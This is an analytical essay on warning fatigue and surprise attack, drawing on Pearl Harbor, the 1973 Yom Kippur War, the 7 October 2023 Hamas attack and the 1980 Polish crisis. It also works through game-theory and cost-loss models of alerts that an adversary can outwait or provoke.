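A government that has paid for a full alert and seen no attack may avoid expensive measures when the next warning comes. Japan surprised American forces in Hawaii in December 1941, and Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, after earlier alerts had ended without an attack. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli officers had often seen similar activity in Gaza without an attack following. All three surprises also had other causes.

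### Hawaii, 1940–41

On 17 June 1940 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army commander in Hawaii, Charles Herron, to put his whole defensive organisation on alert against a possible raid across the Pacific. Herron's men stood by their guns with live ammunition for several weeks, and no raid came. The Japanese navy began detailed planning for the Pearl Harbor attack only around the start of 1941, so this was a false alarm in the strict sense. Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor also describes lesser alerts in July 1941, when the United States froze Japanese assets, and in October, when the Japanese cabinet fell, and Hawaii was not attacked either time.

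On 27 November 1941 the Navy sent its Hawaiian command a war warning, and the Army told Herron's successor, Walter Short, that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short chose the lowest of his three alert levels, which guarded only against sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that sentries could watch them, which made them easy to bomb on 7 December.

It is hard to attribute Short's choice to the 1940 alert. He took command only in February 1941, so he had not been through it. His orders were also different. In 1940 Marshall had named the threat and ordered a full alert, whereas the November 1941 message did not mention a raid on Hawaii, left the measures to Short and instructed him not to alarm civilians. Copple notes that the Navy also withheld from the Army its discovery that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. A commander in a place with no history of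 alerts could easily have made the same choice. The earlier alerts may still have made a full alert look like a waste of training time, and Short later gave lost training time as one of his reasons for avoiding one.

There is better evidence that false submarine reports did harm. By Wohlstetter's count, the staff of Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet commander, had checked seven reports of submarines near Pearl Harbor in the week before the attack, and all were false. At about 3:20 a.m. on 7 December, a minesweeper reported a periscope to the destroyer USS *Ward*. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, the periscope belonged to a Japanese midget submarine, but a search found nothing, the contact was dismissed as bogus and the *Ward*'s captain went back to sleep. At 6:30 another ship sighted a small conning tower. The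 *Ward* attacked the submarine and reported the attack, but Kimmel was still waiting for confirmation when the first bombs fell at about 7:55.

Seven false reports in a week were a fair reason to doubt another sighting, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a destroyer had fired on a submarine its crew could see. Sailors could have manned their guns in the time spent waiting for confirmation.

The duty officer could have dismissed that morning's radar warning even if he had never heard a false alarm. When operators picked up approaching aircraft at 7:02, he told them to disregard the contact because he thought the planes were American bombers arriving from the mainland.

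### Israel's spring alert, 1973

Eli Zeira became head of Israeli military intelligence in October 1972. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes ministers and commanders discussing reports that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of the year. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, expected local shooting along the Suez Canal. Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". Golda Meir, the prime minister, was less sure: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat then dropped the plan for the time being, which seemed to prove Zeira right.

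In spring 1973 new reports pointed to an Egyptian attack in mid-May. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing for war in Operation Blue-White, according to *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025). The army called up some reservists, formed new units ahead of schedule and moved equipment closer to the fronts. Zeira thought war was unlikely. On 24 April he told ministers that the reports came from authorised sources but that Egypt knew it could not win and was inflating the threat of war, according to minutes described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*.

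Sadat's memoirs quote Dayan as saying Sadat had made him mobilise twice, at a cost of $10 million each time. The figure is only a rough guide to what the alert cost, because the remark is second-hand and was reported by an opponent who was pleased to have fooled Dayan.

The Egyptian army stood down, and insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm. According to the 2025 article, neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analysis after that. The storm studies measured whether a false alarm reduced people's trust in a single source, but in this case the Egyptian stand-down also made one adviser more influential than another.

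Peace in May should have made Meir trust Zeira only a little more. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose Elazar had put the chance of war in May at 40 per cent, Zeira had put it at 5 per cent, and Meir had trusted them equally. Peace was 95 per cent likely on Zeira's odds and 60 per cent on Elazar's, so her trust in Zeira should have risen from 50 to 61 per cent. If both men had then given the same odds for October, her own estimate of the chance of war would have been about 19 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent if she had still trusted them equally.

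### Whether Egypt meant to attack in May

Many Israelis came to believe that Egypt and Syria had been about to attack that spring and that Israel's preparations had deterred them, which would make the warning self-negating. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects that account, using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, that their measures were for the medium and long term, and that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If this is right, Israelis partly misremembered the expensive mobilisation that supposedly made Israel reluctant to mobilise again.

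Israel still had reason for concern. Its intelligence services had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and in April Egypt received Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft that could do so. In response, the government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. That was close to when the war actually began, but the army did not follow the directive when the time came.

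Other accounts hold that an attack really was planned for May. According to the 2025 article on Zeira, Sadat postponed it because Syria's president, Hafez Assad, needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, took credit for getting the Soviets to persuade Sadat to wait until after a summit in June. *We Will be Two Ismails* argues instead that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October. Sadat himself later claimed that he had never intended to fight in May and had only wanted to mislead Israel.

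The minutes are strong evidence of what Israeli leaders thought. The Egyptian memoirs are weaker evidence of what Sadat intended, because someone who has achieved surprise can easily claim that an earlier delay was planned. But in all these accounts, Egypt was preparing for a war later in 1973. Zeira was right that Egypt would not attack in May, but his reason, that Egypt thought itself too weak, also made an attack in October seem less likely than it was.

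### The decisions of October 1973

In late September Egypt announced an exercise near the canal for 1–7 October. King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew to Israel on 25 September to warn that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Israel had already received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources that month.

In early October Syria had about 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2 in May. Aryeh Shalev, who ran intelligence research under Zeira, explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. He reminded Meir that military intelligence had been right in May, and again judged the risk of war to be low. His reminder is the most direct evidence that the spring alert affected the advice in October.

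Egypt's earlier exercises made Shalev's explanation plausible, but they had been smaller. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, found in its partial report, *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, that the forces at the front were of unprecedented size. Israeli intelligence had nevertheless explained them as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. Past exercises are a good reason to discount a similar buildup, but a much weaker one when the buildup is far larger.

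The intelligence staff were divided, and by 5 October five of the six senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Nobody outside the directorate, including ministers, knew this. Zeira had also declined to switch on some of Israel's most sensitive listening equipment, which might have produced clearer evidence.

On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira considered war extremely unlikely, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. But he did not call up the reserves that day. According to The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'*, he said, "We don't have conclusive indications that they want to attack," but admitted that he could not rule out an attack. Overnight the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sent a warning of war, and at 8:05 a.m. on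 6 October Meir's advisers met to discuss how many reservists to mobilise. The attack began just before 2 p.m.

So Elazar took the cheaper measures and put off the expensive one, as a commander might after an unnecessary mobilisation, but there are other explanations. Harkabi, in *Interlude*, describes a fear that total mobilisation would escalate the crisis. INSS adds that Elazar and Dayan failed to see that the regular army might struggle to contain an attack until the reserves arrived. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) reports that in April the air force commander had assured Elazar that his aircraft could hold off any Egyptian bridgehead for 24 hours and make up for the shortage of tanks in the Sinai. If Elazar believed this, he had less reason to call up reservists on an uncertain warning, whatever had happened in May.

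Political assumptions also encouraged calm. Shalom (2024), in *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War*, examines a July 1973 speech in which Dayan argued to senior security officials that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a war in the Middle East. Shalom finds that Israeli leaders underestimated Egypt's willingness to defy Moscow. The spring alert strengthened Zeira's position and gave his staff an argument for waiting, but there were already several other sources of confidence.

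Elazar later acknowledged that calling up the reserves a day or two sooner would have changed the war and reduced Israel's casualties, according to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*.

### The night before 7 October 2023

Fifty years later, Israeli officers again compared new signs with earlier ones that had proved harmless. On the evening of 6 October 2023, the domestic security agency Shin Bet noticed that dozens of mobile-phone SIM cards, some of them Israeli, had become active in Gaza. They turned out to be for Hamas's elite Nukhba force to use in the attack. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* gives this sequence:

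| When | What intelligence officers noticed | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| From 9 p.m. | Dozens of active SIM cards | This happened every few weeks |
| After 11:30 p.m. | "Movements" within Hamas | Hamas feared assassinations after a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting |
| About an hour later | More unusual activity | Routine checks |
| Later still | A local irregularity in Hamas's rocket force | None reported |

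At 3:03 a.m. Shin Bet told other security bodies that the signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity". Commanders asked for two drones and higher air-defence readiness. They recalled some officers, but not the battalion commanders who were on leave. Senior intelligence officers agreed that the evidence did not justify even the lowest level of alert. At 4:30 the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said anything was possible but did not raise the alert level. Hamas attacked about two hours later and killed nearly 1,200 people.

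Both official inquiries found that officers discounted the signs because similar ones had earlier proved harmless. Shin Bet's investigation found that agents dismissed the activation of 45 cards because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year before, according to *What went wrong?* (Michigan Public, 2025). The Israeli army's inquiry found that officers explained away five signs, mainly by pointing to similar incidents in previous weeks, months and years, according to *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* (Ynetnews). *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) reports that during Passover 2022 Shin Bet and the army had interpreted a similar activation as a drill. Both organisations were investigating themselves, but they had little to gain by inventing this mistake.

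Officers had learned to treat the cards as normal, often without issuing a warning. This differs from warning fatigue in the usual sense, in which people grow tired of repeated alerts.

How much they should have discounted the cards depends on how often Hamas activated them. If Hamas did so every three weeks for ten years, or about 170 times, and only the last activation preceded a major attack, the chance of such an attack after any one activation was about 0.6 per cent. If it did so only once a year, the chance was 10 per cent. Shin Bet's comparison with the previous year and the remark about "every few weeks" therefore imply very different chances of attack. Even 0.6 per cent could justify a minor measure such as cancelling leave, which was worthwhile at 0.5 per cent in the earlier border example.

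Officers also needed to ask how often all these signs had appeared together. Each had an innocent explanation, and a drill could have produced several at once. But earlier SIM activations that proved harmless were a poor guide to a night when the rocket force was also behaving oddly. Secrecy made this harder to judge, because few people saw all the information. The army's inquiry concluded that a single authority who had seen it all would probably have issued an alert.

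### The belief that Hamas could not mount a large attack

James Wirtz, a scholar of strategic surprise, argues in Military Strategy Magazine that Israeli officials largely accepted the reports of Hamas's planning and training but did not believe that Hamas could carry out such an ambitious attack. Israel had obtained versions of the battle plan in 2018 and 2022, and in July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was practising parts of it. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence still judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier in only a few places.

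Wirtz explains this with what he calls Handel's risk paradox, which is separate from the paradox of self-negating warnings. A very risky attack seems so unlikely that the victim does not prepare for it, which makes it less risky. The Israelis judged Hamas's plan by how it would fare against an alert army. That reasoning was circular, because the army would be alert only if someone took the plan seriously.

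The harmless SIM card activations made officers think that any attack was unlikely that night, whereas this belief about Hamas's abilities limited how much damage they expected. Israel National News reports that Shin Bet and the army later said they had expected rockets or a very limited intrusion. Suppose that an alert causes a loss of 1 and halves the loss from an attack. If officers expect a raid that would cause a loss of 20, they should alert when the probability of attack is above 10 per cent. If they expect an invasion that would cause a loss of 2,000, they should alert when it is above 0.1 per cent. At a probability of 0.6 per cent, they should therefore alert only if they expect an invasion.

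The belief about Hamas's abilities probably mattered more. If officers had taken the SIM cards seriously but still expected a small raid, they would probably have prepared only for that. The belief had also shaped the defences years earlier. According to DW, military planners expected a ground attack at no more than eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes. Still, even a limited alert could have brought commanders back and put soldiers in position, and according to the army's inquiry, it might at least have disrupted the invasion.

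### Mobilising in case of doubt

Handel (1977) concluded from the 1973 war that when a surprise attack is possible, it is always safer to mobilise, even at very high cost, especially for a state as vulnerable as Israel. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, he added that armies must not relax during frequent mobilisations and need elaborate criteria for distinguishing real alarms from false ones.

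The advice was sound for October 1973. Suppose that a limited call-up cost $10 million and would have reduced Israel's losses in a war by $1 billion. The cost-loss rule would then have justified it if the chance of war was above 1 per cent, even before counting the lives it might have saved. But most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, so a full call-up lasting weeks would have taken many people away from their jobs. If that cost $200 million for the same benefit, the threshold would be 20 per cent. The case for mobilising therefore depends on how large and how long the mobilisation would be.

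Handel's rule also does not define "doubt". Israel had war scares in December 1972 and spring 1973, then 11 foreign warnings in one month. An army that mobilised for every sign like those in Gaza might have done so every few weeks. No one could sustain that, and telling soldiers not to relax would not have prevented fatigue.

Handel's criteria for sorting alarms are more useful. They include the behaviour of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilisation in more than one enemy country, and both pointed to danger in October 1973. Syria and Egypt had massed forces at the same time. Israel National News reports that Zeira told the General Staff that 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries for reasons he did not know. The Soviet Union was in fact evacuating its advisers' families. But Handel wrote his list after the war, when he knew which signs had mattered. Applying the criteria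 to scares that ended peacefully as well would be a fairer test.

### Defences that do not depend on a warning

Handel also advised armies to plan for no warning time. A permanent defence costs money every day, but it spares leaders from deciding whether each new scare is real. Suppose a government faces six scares a year and answers each with a call-up costing 10. A standing force that gives the same protection for less than 60 a year is cheaper, and it also protects the country when no warning comes.

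Some standing measures are modest, such as a rule that keeps more troops and commanders in place on holidays. Israeli border units were at half strength on 7 October 2023 because of the Sabbath and a Jewish holiday, and the battalion commanders on leave remained on leave after the first warning signs appeared. Such a rule would not have required anyone to predict an invasion. It might have slowed the thousands of attackers until help came, though it would not have stopped them by itself.

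Leaders risk trusting a defence they have never tested. Israel overestimated its barrier around Gaza in 2023, as it had overestimated its regular army and air force in 1973. Handel recommended frequent exercises under conditions of surprise. These should include an attack much larger than intelligence considers likely, because Israel's plans in 2023 failed against an attack of that kind. The results would also help set the threshold for calling up reserves. Leaders can wait for better evidence if regular troops can hold for two days, but must mobilise on a much weaker warning if those troops can hold for only a few hours.

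## Warning against an adversary who can wait

Unlike a storm, an enemy who sees an alert can hold back, keep his forces ready and attack after the defenders have stood down. In the meantime the alert looks like a false alarm, so leaders may trust the next warning less even though the danger remains.

### When waiting pays

In the invented crisis between Marland and Toria, suppose that Toria has decided to attack but finds Marland's army on alert. Attacking now would be worth 40 to Toria, and a surprise attack would be worth 100. Toria can also wait a week, at a cost of 15 in supplies and strained relations with its ally, and then attack whether or not the alert has ended. If *s* is the chance that Marland stands down during the week, waiting is worth

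100*s* + 40(1 − *s*) − 15.

This is more than 40 when *s* is above 15/60, or 25 per cent. In general, the attacker does better by waiting when the chance of a stand-down is greater than the loss from waiting divided by the gain from surprise, which is a version of the cost-loss rule applied to his own decision.

Some attackers, such as a small terrorist cell, can succeed only by surprise. If an attack on an alerted defender would be worth −20, the attacker would rather give up, which is worth zero. He then waits whenever 100*s* is more than 15, which means whenever the chance of a stand-down is above 15 per cent. An alert stops this attacker from striking today, but he also needs less persuading to try again next week.

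### Why a predictable response fails

Suppose Marland's cabinet sees a 50 per cent chance that Toria means to attack. If the cabinet always stands down after one quiet week, waiting is worth 85 to Toria, so Toria will always wait if it means to attack. The cabinet then learns nothing from the quiet week, and the chance of an attack is still 50 per cent when the soldiers go home.

If the cabinet always stays on alert, waiting is worth only 25 to Toria, so Toria will attack at once if it means to attack at all. A quiet week would then mean that Toria was bluffing, and the cabinet would have no reason to stay on alert for a second week. But if the cabinet stood down after a quiet week, Toria would again do better by waiting.

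Game theory resolves this kind of circle by having each side choose at random, with odds that leave the other side indifferent between its options. After a quiet week, Marland should stay on alert with a probability of 75 per cent, which makes waiting worth exactly 40 to Toria. If Toria means to attack, it should wait just often enough to leave Marland's cabinet indifferent between a second week on alert and standing down. That frequency depends on Marland's threshold, which is the cost of another week on alert divided by the loss that the alert would avoid.

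| Marland's threshold for a second week | Chance that Toria waits, if it means to attack | Overall chance of a surprise attack | Overall chance of a second week on alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.3% | 38% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.4% | 42% |
| 25% | 33% | 4.2% | 50% |

Cheap alerts protect Marland mainly by making Toria less willing to wait. Surprisingly, Marland spends more time on alert when alerts are expensive, as the last column shows. After a quiet week it stays on alert three times in four in every row, because that figure depends only on what Toria stands to gain. But Toria waits more often when alerts are expensive, so more crises are still unresolved in the second week.

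No cabinet knows an enemy's payoffs well enough to calculate the precise odds, so the pattern matters more. An enemy can also misjudge how soon the defenders will tire.

### A terrorist who defers his attack

A commentary in War on the Rocks defends public terrorism alerts partly on the ground that greater vigilance might make an enemy scrap his plans, but he might instead postpone them. Bakshi and Pinker's *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (2018) models that possibility as a game over time between a defender and a terrorist, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the defender warns the public, the terrorist may defer his attack, and the public may then mistake the warning for a false alarm.

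The defender in this model is competent and has no political motive for issuing warnings. Even so, Bakshi and Pinker find that the prospect of false alarms can lead either to long stretches of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels. Officials who keep an alert in force for months may therefore be responding sensibly to a patient enemy rather than playing politics or protecting themselves.

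Two of their other results seem counterintuitive. A rise in the cost of issuing warnings can make warnings more frequent, as it does in the Marland example. An increase in the terrorist's readiness can make attacks less frequent, probably because the defender becomes more vigilant against a more dangerous opponent. Something similar happens in the example if waiting becomes easier for Toria, so that it loses 5 instead of 15 from a week's delay. Marland then has to stay on alert after about 92 per cent of quiet weeks instead of 75. With Marland's threshold at 10 per cent, the overall chance of a surprise attack falls from 1.4 to 0.5 per cent. But Marland is no better or worse off in this example, because it loses as much from the extra time on alert as it gains from the lower chance of surprise.

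The public's failure to consider that a terrorist might be waiting is central to this model. People who understood this would treat a quiet month as weaker evidence of a false alarm. Explaining it to the public might reduce fatigue, but it would also give the government an excuse whenever it issued a warning and no attack followed.

### An expert who has to stay believed

*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models warning and acting as separate roles, held by an expert and a decision maker who face an adversary. In each period the expert receives a private and sometimes misleading signal about whether an attack is feasible, then chooses what to tell the decision maker. Warnings are what economists call cheap talk, because sending one carries no direct penalty and the decision maker cannot verify it. The expert wants the decision maker to act on the current warning and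 to believe later ones. The adversary can damage the expert's credibility by delaying an attack.

Such delays increase warning fatigue, but they also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because he wants to avoid raising too many false alarms. Kolb and Conitzer show that the second effect can outweigh the first. The interests of the expert and the decision maker are then more closely aligned, and both are better off than they would be against a threat that did not react.

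An example much simpler than their model shows how this could happen. Suppose an expert receives four strong signals a year, half of them right, and many weak ones, a tenth of them right. He wants the minister to act on all of them, perhaps because he would share the blame for an attack but does not pay for the alerts. The minister will tolerate five warnings a year that come to nothing. The expert warns on every strong signal, and then on weak ones until he reaches that limit.

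If the adversary attacks whenever he can, warning on the four strong signals produces two apparent false alarms on average. That leaves room for three more, so the expert can also warn on about three weak signals. If the adversary holds back whenever there is a warning, all four warnings on strong signals look like false alarms, and the expert can add only one warning on a weak signal. The share of warnings based on strong signals is therefore higher in the second case, at 80 per cent compared with about 55. Fewer warnings are followed by an attack, but each warning is more likely to mean that an attack was feasible.

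The minister gains if alerts on the weak signals did more harm than good. The expert can gain too, if the minister responds more readily knowing that a warning now usually means a strong signal. Delay may also help both directly, since an attack that is feasible this month may not be next month.

The example assumes that the expert wants to warn too often. An analyst who already fears false alarms more than he should has no exaggeration to correct, and an enemy's delays would make him even less willing to warn. The expert must also expect to need his credibility later, which an official about to retire may not. The example also depends on how many failures the minister tolerates. If the limit were three a year instead of five, the expert would have to withhold some of the strong warnings as well.

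Given these conditions, the result is not a good reason to welcome an enemy's delays in general. But it does show that if the enemy has begun to wait, a service with a rising false-alarm ratio may have become more careful.

Kolb and Conitzer also find that the expert's ability to exaggerate sometimes benefits both the expert and the decision maker, because it can lead to more defensive action, which causes the adversary to delay longer. A minister who decides each case separately may ignore that a reputation for frequent alerts discourages attacks. An expert who overstates the danger can offset this mistake, but the minister could also correct it himself by lowering his threshold for an alert, which seems better because nobody has to mislead him.

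### Making an alert harder to outwait

An alert of fixed length becomes easier to outwait as it goes on. Suppose Toria knows Marland's alert will last five weeks. On the first day, Toria would lose 75 by waiting for it to end, more than the 60 it would gain from surprise. But if Toria's forces become ready only when two weeks remain, Toria would lose 30 by waiting, so waiting is worthwhile.

Marland could instead draw lots each week, with a 20 per cent chance of ending the alert. The alert would still last five weeks on average. However long it had already lasted, Toria would lose 15 by waiting another week, with a 20 per cent chance of gaining 60. The expected gain of 12 is less than the loss of 15, so waiting would never be worthwhile.

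The lottery would be hard to defend at an inquiry. One alert in five would end after a single week, possibly while enemy divisions were still at the border, and about one in ten would last more than ten weeks. The lottery would also leave the country exposed once an alert ended. A more practical version would keep the warning in force until the enemy withdrew, and vary only expensive measures such as the number of reservists on duty. An enemy watching the barracks could not predict a good week to attack, and analysts would not have to pretend that the danger had passed.

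For terrorism, Bakshi and Pinker similarly recommend separating public warnings from the deployment of security forces. If guards appear and leave with each warning, a terrorist can infer from the end of the warning that the guards have gone. Suppose half of the 60 he gains from surprise comes from an inattentive public and half from absent guards. If the guards stay after the warning lapses, waiting can gain him only 30. Since he loses 15 by waiting, he benefits from it only when the chance of a lapse is above 50 per cent.

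Searching for the attacker while he waits has a similar effect. If Marland has a one-in-five chance each week of finding and ruining Toria's plan, Toria should wait only when the chance of a stand-down is above about 48 per cent. A quiet period after a warning is therefore a good time to spend more on investigation, even though leaders are most inclined to cut spending then.

The other remedy is to make alertness so easy to sustain that it need never end. RAND's *Don't Scare the Public with Vague Warnings* (2001), published the month after the attacks of 11 September, argues for treating terrorism as the United States treats earthquakes, because people cannot do much with a vague warning. The country had largely stopped relying on earthquake warnings and turned to stronger buildings and permanent precautions at home and at work. An enemy cannot outwait a permanent precaution, and nobody can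 mistake it for a false alarm.

Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can choose another target. Richter (2025) reports research by Kyle Hunt of the University at Buffalo and others on how adversaries change their plans when they learn of new security measures, which suggests that announcing a measure such as better baggage scanners can help attackers work out which places are defended, and how. Keeping some measures secret would make it harder to choose a soft target. But guards can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about them, so secrecy suits measures meant to catch or survive an attack better than measures meant to prevent one.

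### Alarms that an adversary creates on purpose

An adversary can also provoke alerts by massing troops and sending them home, feeding false dates to an agent or phoning in a bomb threat. In the Marland example, surprise is worth 60 to Toria. If a staged alarm costs Toria 5 and makes Marland ten percentage points less likely to respond to the real attack, the alarm brings Toria an expected benefit of 6, for a net gain of 1. The net gain is larger if Toria also values making Marland spend money on each response.

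If routine activity already causes harmless alarms, an adversary can hide his preparations in it without staging anything, as Egypt did with its exercise in 1973.

Defenders' own drills add to the problem. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* treats both drills and false bomb threats as experiences that can make people less willing to obey an evacuation order, and its model supports announcing drills in advance. An announced drill gives people no reason to think the authority has made a mistake. Nobody will announce a hoax in advance, so the authority has to identify it afterwards and tell people it was a hoax.

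Staging alarms is risky for the attacker. A large troop movement shows the defender which units would take part and how they would travel, and each response gives the defender practice. The alarm may also prompt lasting improvements, as the spring scare of 1973 did in Israel. A staged alarm has to resemble the real preparations closely, or a careful analyst will not treat it as a precedent.

There is very little evidence on how often adversaries have done this. Grabo only suspected that enemy intelligence had planted the Korean invasion dates, and Sadat's claim to have staged the 1973 spring scare is disputed. Whaley found 17 surprise attacks that followed false alerts, but five of these involved some authentic warnings, and the alerts in the other 12 may have been honest mistakes. His list also consists almost entirely of operations that went ahead, so it would miss staged alarms with no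 subsequent attack.

A defender can prepare for staged alarms without knowing how common they are, by comparing the cost of each response with the cost of provoking it. If moving troops to the border costs Toria 5 and Marland responds with a call-up costing 10, Toria can afford to repeat the exercise. If Marland instead disperses aircraft and cancels leave at a cost of 0.05, Toria spends a hundred times as much as Marland on each false alarm. An anonymous threat costs almost nothing to send, so on its own it should lead only to checks the defender can afford to repeat indefinitely.

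## Judging an alert after which no attack came

After an alert ends without an attack, leaders have to decide whether to take the same measures next time. The answer depends partly on whether the alert stopped an attack or nobody was going to attack.

### Handel's paradox

Handel described a paradox, now named after him, in which news of a coming attack leads the defender to mobilise, and the mobilisation leads the enemy to delay or cancel. The intelligence service may then lose credibility even though its warning was right, because a forecast of war followed by peace looks like an error. The dispute over Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 is of this kind.

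Sociologists already knew the general mechanism. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) is mainly about false predictions that come true, such as a rumour of insolvency that ruins a sound bank because its depositors believe it. A footnote names the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour enough to prevent the predicted event. A prediction of war can have either effect, whereas a forecast of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Merton described two nations that each arm because they think war is inevitable, until their preparations help to bring it about.

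Warnings that stop attacks also drop out of the historical record. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, finds that surprise succeeded every time a state attempted it in the twentieth century. But an attack that planners cancel because the defenders are alert may never count as an attempt. Gat's finding would therefore be much the same whether warnings never worked or often stopped attacks before they began.

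### What has to be true for a warning to have prevented an attack

A rumour about a bank works directly on the depositors. A warning of attack takes a longer route, because it has to move the defender's own government first and then the enemy's. For the claim "our warning prevented it" to be true, four things must hold:

1. The adversary intended to attack.
2. The defender responded in a way that outsiders could see.
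3. The adversary learned of the response in time.
4. The adversary called off or postponed the attack because of it.

If any of these is false, the warning did not prevent the attack, however well the others are documented. For instance, an alert did not deter an enemy who noticed it, disregarded it and was then stopped by bad weather.

Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance that an adversary had planned an attack, and that an alert deters half of planned attacks. In 100 such crises, 60 adversaries had no plan, 20 dropped their plans because of the alert and 20 attacked anyway. Eighty alerts ended quietly, and 20 of those 80, or 25 per cent, prevented an attack. In general, if *p* is the chance that an attack was planned and *d* is the share of planned attacks that the alert deters,

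chance that a quiet alert prevented an attack = *pd* / (1 − *p* + *pd*).

The value of *d* depends on the last three links. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the response is visible, an 80 per cent chance that the enemy then learns of it in time and a 70 per cent chance that he then changes his mind, *d* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or only about a half, even though each link is likely to hold.

| Chance that an attack was planned | Alert deters a quarter of planned attacks | Alert deters half | Alert deters nine in ten |
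|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 40% | 14% | 25% | 38% |
| 70% | 37% | 54% | 68% |

The chance that an alert prevented an attack cannot exceed the chance that an attack was planned. If an intelligence service put the chance of a planned attack at 40 per cent before the alert, it cannot claim after a quiet month that there is an 80 per cent chance that the alert prevented a war. It would need new evidence about the enemy's plans to make that claim.

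The calculation also assumes that only the alert could stop a planned attack. If a fifth of the 40 planned attacks would have been cancelled anyway, because an ally backed out or a president fell ill, the alert could deter only the other 32. It deters half of those, so the chance that an alert prevented an attack, given that none came, falls to 16 in 84, or 19 per cent.

An alert with a low figure can still have been a good decision. In the original example, the alert had a 20 per cent chance of preventing an attack when the cabinet ordered it, so the cost-loss rule would justify it at any cost below a fifth of the possible loss.

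### Evidence that separates deterrence from error

The most direct evidence is an order to attack, a later order cancelling it and a record of the reason, all from the enemy's archives. A plan alone proves little, because general staffs write plans for wars that nobody intends to fight. Leaders may also decide in conversation and leave no record, and those who write memoirs have reputations to protect. Most archives open decades later, if at all, too late to help a cabinet facing the next build-up.

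Dates are often easier to find than other evidence, and they can rule out the claim that an alert prevented an attack. The Dutch alert of November 1939, for example, came after Hitler had already postponed the attack, so it could not have caused the postponement. If the cancellation came after the alert, the claim could be true, but the order of events doesn't prove it, because a state that was bluffing would also send its troops home eventually.

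Abandoned preparations are better evidence of intention. A bluffing state wants the other side to see its tanks, whereas an attacker who counts on surprise hides what he can. The strongest evidence is therefore preparations that the adversary concealed and then quietly undid, especially if they cost a lot and would be useless in a bluff. Suppose analysts would find hidden medical stocks near the border in 80 per cent of crises where an alert had stopped a real attack, but in only 20 per cent of other crises that ended without one. Finding such stocks would raise the probability that the alert deterred an attack from 25 to 57 per cent. Searching properly and finding none would lower it to 8 per cent.

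Analysts also have to list what else could have changed the adversary's mind and check what happened when each possible cause went away. In the invented crisis between Marland and Toria, floods closed the roads around the time Marland's brigades arrived. If Toria's divisions had begun to move as soon as the roads dried, with the brigades still in place, the floods would have been the better explanation. The brigades would have been the better explanation if the divisions had stayed put after the roads dried and moved only once the brigades left.

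### Poland, December 1980

In 1980, strikes in Poland led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that Soviet leaders saw as a threat to Communist rule. That November the Strategic Warning Staff (1980), an American intelligence office, reported that Moscow might be losing confidence in the Polish leaders' ability or will to reverse the trend. According to Przystanek Historia's *Deterrence through publicising*, the CIA issued an alert memorandum on 2 December, and President Jimmy Carter warned European leaders and the governments of China and India that the Soviet Union might intervene.

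On 3 December Carter sent a hotline message to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the White House publicly described an "unprecedented" buildup of Soviet forces along the Polish border. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis records that the CIA received an urgent message from a highly valued source on 4 December. The source, a Polish staff officer named Ryszard Kukliński, reported that 18 Soviet, Czechoslovak and East German divisions were to be ready to enter Poland on 8 December, but they did not enter.

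The middle links of the chain are very strong here. The Carter administration wanted its warnings to be seen, and the hotline message left no doubt that Brezhnev knew of them. *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980-1981*, a CIA history by former agency official Douglas MacEachin, reports that Carter said the probability of intervention was "sufficiently high" to justify whatever steps Western governments could take to influence Moscow. This is the reasoning of the cost-loss rule, and it doesn't imply that Carter thought an invasion more likely than not, although his administration also called the move imminent.

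The evidence of intention is much more mixed. An essay in VoegelinView argues that the Warsaw Pact planned to invade in both December 1980 and March 1981, and that Washington understood both plans correctly. Nelson, in a retrospective on US Army Europe's estimates, reports that the command's analysts dismissed the warnings of an "imminent" Soviet invasion. From October 1980 they warned instead that the Polish authorities were planning martial law.

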